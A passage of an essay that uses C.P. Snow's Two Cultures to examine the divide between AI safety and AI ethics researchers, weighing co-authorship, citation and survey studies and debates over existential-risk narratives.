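The atomists' practical complaints are stronger. Greene and colleagues say that ethics reviewers have sometimes rejected work without good reason. Their example is a paper on explaining how a language model behaves, which reviewers might reject because the model is biased, even though the method is meant to expose such bias. Their chess example is weaker. Fruit, a program released as open source in 2004, could not match the best human players, but later, almost unbeatable programs improved on its ideas. This shows that imperfect work can be valuable, but nobody had an ethical objection to Fruit, so it is little evidence of whether ethics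 reviews hold back useful work.

### Four remedies

Greene and colleagues propose a different remedy for each of four groups:

- Engineers, computer scientists and others who absorb atomism without noticing it should receive a moral education, including the history of why philosophers came to doubt the separation of facts and values.
- Economists and quantitative social scientists, who hold atomist views openly, should get incentives, such as prizes for good impact statements or rewards for teaching ethics courses with philosophers and lawyers.
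- Technology activists should study philosophy and law, so that they can present a harm as a case of discrimination, for example, instead of threatening their opponents.
- Humanities scholars who review papers should have technical training, perhaps with accreditation after an internship in industry or a computer science department.

They also recommend an exercise adapted from the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. Before answering a colleague's worry, a researcher must restate it until the colleague agrees the restatement is accurate, and then try to imagine the colleague's point of view.

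Like Snow, Greene and colleagues rely heavily on education, but their demands on the two sides are more equal. They also share his weakness of grouping too many attitudes together. In their scheme, atomists tend towards individualism and free markets, and holists towards feminism and communitarianism, the view that people owe much of who they are to their communities. But an engineer might dislike impact statements simply because the instructions are vague. The paper is historical and conceptual, and includes no survey of how many data scientists fit either type. Greene and colleagues admit that their scheme hides variety, and that the exercises may not work on social media, where the worst arguments take place. One of the three identifies as mostly an atomist, another as mostly a holist, and the third as a moderate.

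AI safety researchers are hard to place in this scheme. Many of them work on technical puzzles, as an atomist would. But those who signed the pause letter made a steward's argument, that research should be limited because of what it might do to society.

### Other writers who name Snow

Several other writers use Snow to discuss AI or technology more widely, each for a different pair of groups. Lawrence and Spector (2026), in *The Synthesis Is Here*, quote his description of moving between two groups that had almost stopped communicating, and apply it to humanists and technologists. They think these groups must work together, especially at universities, if people are to live well with AI. Snow put physicists and poets at opposite poles in 1959, but Lawrence and Spector count mathematics and the physical sciences among the liberal arts, which places physicists with the poets and opposite the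 people who build products.

Peter Levine's short essay on universities, *the new Two Cultures*, replaces Snow's groups with two others. At one pole are researchers who expect technology to solve problems and companies to bring the solutions to market. At the other are scholars who see technology as a threat to cultures and nature and who criticise market capitalism. Levine notes that almost everyone knows universities produce algorithms and medicines, while some technologists do not know that colleagues are criticising the whole enterprise. His critics resemble many people in AI ethics, but his optimists do not much resemble people in AI safety, who fear the technology and in many cases want to slow it down.

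*The Two Cultures Revisited*, from AIEOU, an Oxford University group concerned with AI in education, uses Snow to introduce the gap between science and the humanities. It lists the need for ethical considerations in scientific progress among Snow's concerns. That sounds more like his critics at the *Spectator*, who said that science gives people power but no guidance on how to use it. Snow thought science already had a moral component. Blackwell's 2025 paper on AI and its ethics, by contrast, uses Snow to separate science from engineering.

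### The humanities' case without Snow

The case for giving the humanities a place in AI does not depend on Snow. Neither the philosopher Shannon Vallor nor Hetan Shah (2026), in *Why AI will fail without the humanities and social sciences*, mentions him. Vallor recalls that science fiction fans she met at technology events in Silicon Valley always named the same five books. Her anecdote resembles Snow's about scientists and Dickens and, like his, is not a systematic survey. Shah, who heads the British Academy, says Care.data, a British plan to link patients' records from family doctors and hospitals, failed because its promoters thought it obviously good and did not engage the public. He also cites David Edgerton, one of Snow's sharpest critics, for the view that people overrate invention and underrate the work of putting inventions to use.

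The philosopher John Tasioulas criticises AI safety more directly in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022). He faults Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works on keeping advanced AI under control, for assuming that the right act is whatever best satisfies people's preferences overall. Tasioulas argues that, on this assumption, it could be right to feed a few Christians to the lions if enough Romans enjoyed watching. He thinks ethics has to include the question of what people should want, and that no single quantity can represent everything they value.

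Tasioulas also disagrees with Kate Crawford, a prominent critic of the AI industry, who has urged people to "focus less on ethics and more on power". He replies that she judges power by equality, justice and democracy, and that these are either ethical values or need ethical arguments to defend them. Vallor makes a similar complaint. Both philosophers want more from the humanities than they find in current AI ethics, so AI ethics is not simply the humanities' side of the argument.

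## How well Snow's picture fits the evidence, 2023 to 2026

Snow relied on interviews and party conversations to show that scientists and writers had stopped talking. Researchers who study the split between AI safety and AI ethics have counted joint papers and references, and surveyed people in both fields. They don't invoke Snow, but their results are relevant to each of his five claims.

### Do the two sides know each other's work?

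Roytburg and co-author Beck Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. A paper with only safety keywords counted as safety, one with only ethics keywords as ethics, and one with both as mixed. Roytburg and Miller labeled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers together.

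The two then examined co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and found that 83.1 percent of co-author pairs belonged to the same community. Network researchers call this tendency to link with similar people homophily.

That figure needs a baseline, because some pairs would fall within the same group by chance. If safety researchers fill a share p of the places in co-author pairs, and everyone chooses partners at random, then p² + (1 − p)² of the pairs will be within the same group. That is 50 percent if the two groups are equal, and 68 percent if they fill 80 and 20 percent of the places.

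Here the groups are close to equal in size. Of the pairs that include a safety researcher, 73.5 percent are all-safety, and of those that include an ethics researcher, 68.2 percent are all-ethics. Overall, 83.1 percent of pairs are within one group. Together, these figures imply that safety researchers fill about 55 percent of the places, so chance would put about 51 percent of pairs within one group, far below the observed share.

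The split is probably smaller than it looks, though. Co-authors share the keywords that decide their labels because they share papers, so two people who wrote everything together always match. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random, but shuffling removes this automatic match and so can't correct for it. Also, 51 percent of the repeat authors were mixed. The three percentages are consistent only if every pair consists of people counted as safety or ethics, so the calculation seems either to leave mixed authors out or to assign them to a side. A single keyword from the other list is enough to make someone mixed, so the label doesn't prove expertise in both fields. Still, Snow's physicists were less likely to publish even occasional literary work.

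Contact between the fields also depends on a few prolific people, but most of this dependence comes from the shape of the co-author network and has little to do with safety and ethics. The best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest co-author chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled among researchers, the figure is still 52.9 percent. Slightly better evidence of a gap is that 16.9 percent of safety-ethics pairs connect within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are shuffled.

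None of this proves that the two sides fail to understand each other. People can read a field without publishing with its members, and Snow put biologists and physicists in one culture even though the biologists were hazy about physics. References to the other field are a little closer to what he had in mind. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 1,775 papers from FAccT and a similar ethics conference, and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. It found that 75 percent of the ethics papers never refer to AI safety and 60 percent of the safety papers never refer to AI ethics. Neither study tested what researchers knew about the other field, as Snow did when he asked people to describe the Second Law of Thermodynamics.

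Some of the silence between the fields is probably wasteful, because they share problems, including the risk of measuring the wrong thing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a complaint from an ethics paper that many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, do not clearly define what they measure. They also quote a warning from a safety paper that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may only be detecting the word "not" or something similar.

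*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, reports complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers from AI safety keep rediscovering existing methods. The AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual academic venues. One reason they gave was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." This resembles the self-satisfaction Snow described, although it concerns safety researchers' distance from mainstream computer scientists as much as from ethics researchers.

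### Hostility in print and elsewhere

To find out how the fields treat each other, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. One scale measures how seriously the paper discusses the other field's positions, and the other measures how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high. The 3,536 papers with full text fall into four modes:

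| Mode | Discusses the other field | Combines the two | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Open confrontation is rare, occurring in under 1 percent of papers. Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 come from ethics and six from safety. Some argue that fears of losing control are based on abilities that AI systems often lack, and others that a focus on extinction hides harms already happening. The larger number from ethics is consistent with Häggström's impression that most calls for the other side to give way come from AI ethics.

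The names of the modes are stronger than the scoring justifies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper on measuring fairness in loan decisions may have no reason to mention extinction, and it would get the same low scores. The 95.4 percent in that category may reflect ordinary specialisation. Similarly, a courteous rebuttal could count as radical confrontation. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. When the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only moderate, at 0.48 for discussion and 0.38 for combination on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

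People are more polite in papers than elsewhere, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their collection may miss what happens on social media and internet forums. Bristow and colleagues found the subject so sensitive that they withheld some of their references and thanked none of their advisers by name. But *Studying People to Study AI* reports 2026 interviews with experts who described the two communities' goals as aligned. Most of those experts came through a conference that exists to bring the communities together, so they were probably friendlier than average. Snow's second claim fits the public quarrels of 2022 and 2023 quite well but fits the research literature badly. Nobody knows how many researchers on either side dislike the other.

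### Who is hopeful?

Snow's third claim, that scientists are hopeful about social problems and literary intellectuals are not, fits the evidence worst. In AI, the technical side is often the one that fears catastrophe, an idea it took partly from the philosopher Bostrom. AI ethics is not a literary camp either. FAccT belongs to a society of computer scientists, and the ethics papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection include mathematical work on the trade-off between a program's fairness and its accuracy.

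Technical researchers disagree among themselves too. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by four AI researchers, accepts that AI could help kill millions of people, for example through an automated nuclear weapons system. But it argues that flawed, not very intelligent systems are more likely to cause such a disaster than superintelligent ones, and that work on present dangers also protects against later ones.

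Bristow and colleagues think the picture of two camps is a stereotype. They list questions that divide people working on AI: whether it will soon do most economically useful work, whether intelligence can be quantified, whether freely downloadable models are dangerous, and whether people can still steer the technology. Answers may correlate with the two camps, but many people hold combinations of views that fit neither. Some people on the political left take uncontrollable AI seriously and some don't, and the same is true on the right.

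This is a good warning, but Bristow and colleagues have no survey showing how opinions cluster. Two camps might still be a useful approximation, which is how Snow defended his own number. Bristow and colleagues also identify real differences between the camps, and one of these reverses Snow's claim about hope. People in AI ethics are the more hopeful group, if hope means thinking that something can be done. They tend to believe that developers can do a great deal about the social harms of their products. People in AI safety tend to doubt that developers can solve even the technical problem, partly because competition between companies and countries limits what anyone can choose.

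Different expectations about AI progress probably explain only part of the split. Some people on the safety side say that ethics researchers study AI's present effects because they assume it will stay roughly as capable as it is now, while safety researchers expect much more powerful systems soon. If that were the whole explanation, strong evidence either way should bring the two sides together. But AI has become far more capable since 2023, and the studies of 2025 and 2026 still find a divide. Someone can expect rapid progress and still think that the main danger lies in what companies and governments will do with AI.

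### Power, money and attention

Snow thought the traditional culture ran the western world, but neither AI safety nor AI ethics runs the AI industry, so the argument is about which of them has more influence over it and over governments. One interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* said that "the safety groups have money and presence". Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, reports that this one funder has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into work on the arrival of very powerful AI. That sum shows that safety is well funded, but the size of the imbalance is unclear without a comparable total for AI ethics.

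The two preliminary studies that Häggström cites, by Grunewald and Friedrich, found evidence against the better-known complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. This may be because alarm about one danger of AI makes people take the whole subject more seriously.

A much larger test supports them. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms to society, or about its benefits. They were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about current harms.

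This is strong evidence against the idea that a frightened public forgets about bias, but much weaker evidence about how foundations and ministries divide their budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the complaint into two steps. Talk of extinction would have to increase hype and investment, which would then have to draw effort away from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the first step, that ChatGPT's success brought in the investment and the rush to build more AI then made people worry about extinction. However, it accepts that technology executives could distract from current harms by resisting regulation while promising to regulate themselves.

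That last point is close to the strongest AI ethics argument, which is about companies more than newspaper readers. As Bristow and colleagues describe it, a company that warns of future superintelligence can appear to be asking for regulation while avoiding rules for the products it already sells. It may even welcome expensive rules that smaller competitors can't afford. This argument can hold even if extinction risk is real, and a company's profit from talking about the risk is no evidence against it.

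Ethics researchers also ask whose harms count. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy countries' concern with existential risk intensifies investment in the digital economy at the expense of people in the global South, and ignores suffering that is already happening. It mentions misinformation in Kenya that predates large language models. But it also finds the usual discussion of immediate harms inadequate for poorer countries, so it does not simply side with AI ethics.

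A third group fears above all that regulation will slow AI down. Häggström calls its members accelerationists and includes among them the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Accelerationists resemble Snow's scientists, with "the future in their bones", much more than safety researchers do.

The presence of accelerationists makes it harder to say who is on whose side. In a public debate in June 2023, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an AI ethicist, argued together that existential risk from AI was not real. Häggström would rather see ethics and safety join forces against the accelerationists. Émile Torres, a critic of AI safety, groups safety with accelerationism because both have roots in the same futurist movements. Torres also thinks safety researchers would join the race to superintelligence once they thought it safe. Häggström used to find this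 grouping absurd but now sees some support for it, since the heads of the leading AI companies endorse safety while racing ahead.

### What education could remove

Snow's remedy was broader education. Whether it would help here depends on what people disagree about. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want a shared vocabulary that distinguishes disputes about facts from conflicts of value. The 2026 expert study also found much disagreement about method.

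The largest factual dispute is over how likely AI is to escape human control. Teaching can correct mistakes about what the other side believes, but it can't settle a disagreement about a forecast. LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of modern AI, were on opposite sides of the 2023 debate, so a lack of technical education didn't divide them. Bristow and colleagues recommend that opponents work together to identify the assumptions that divide them and then test those assumptions.

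People who agree on the odds of a catastrophe could still disagree about value. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a philosopher who helped to lead a Cambridge centre on existential risk, considers how unlikely a catastrophe must be before people may ignore it. Two people who both put the chance at 1 percent could disagree about whether to ignore it if one counts all the lives at stake, including future ones, and the other gives priority to people who are badly off now. Bristow and colleagues attribute roughly these two outlooks to safety and ethics. A course in moral philosophy would help both people explain their views, but they might still disagree for good reasons.

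The fields also meet in print most often over values. Of the papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified, moral reasoning is a subject of about 31 percent of the bridging papers and about 31 percent of the confrontational ones, compared with 10 percent of the disengaged ones. Familiarity with the question of whose values an AI system should follow leads some researchers to cooperate and others to object.

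Education could plausibly help most with disagreements about method. *Studying People to Study AI* surveyed 93 researchers, who rated ways of investigating four risks, including biased decisions and human extinction. Researchers from different disciplines largely agreed on how serious the risks were but differed more over evidence. Technical researchers had a weaker preference for studies with human participants than researchers who study technology in its social setting. They also worked less often with other disciplines. One technical researcher thought that findings from interviews might be easier to manipulate than numbers. Another participant, responding to this kind of doubt, said that "you can still learn a lot from 10 people" if the questions are good.

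But lack of time and money held the participants back more than ignorance of method did. Asked to rate obstacles to their own research with people from 0 to 4, they gave lack of time an average of 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and uncertainty about methods 1.6. One abandoned study would have cost $300,000, while another researcher put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she feared that colleagues would say she was there to do "'woman' research". A broader curriculum would do little about lack of time, lack of money or concerns about status.

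Proposals for closing the gap mostly go beyond schooling. Roytburg and Miller want benchmarks that jointly test whether a model resists misuse and whether it treats groups fairly, and conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together. Experience with shared venues is mixed so far. Participants in the 2026 expert study valued the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, but one said that its attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year". The researchers who ran the study also warn of "human-washing", which means including human participants for the sake of appearances. Compulsory co-authorship could go wrong in the same way if teams add a social scientist's name just to satisfy the rule.

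Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh make the narrower proposal of looking for problems that need both kinds of knowledge, rather than merging communities and worldviews, which might dilute useful differences. For example, some methods for making language models less toxic have also biased their predictions against marginalised groups. A safety researcher may know how to build such a safeguard, and an ethics researcher may know how to find out whom it harms. They could work on this problem together even if they disagree about extinction risk.
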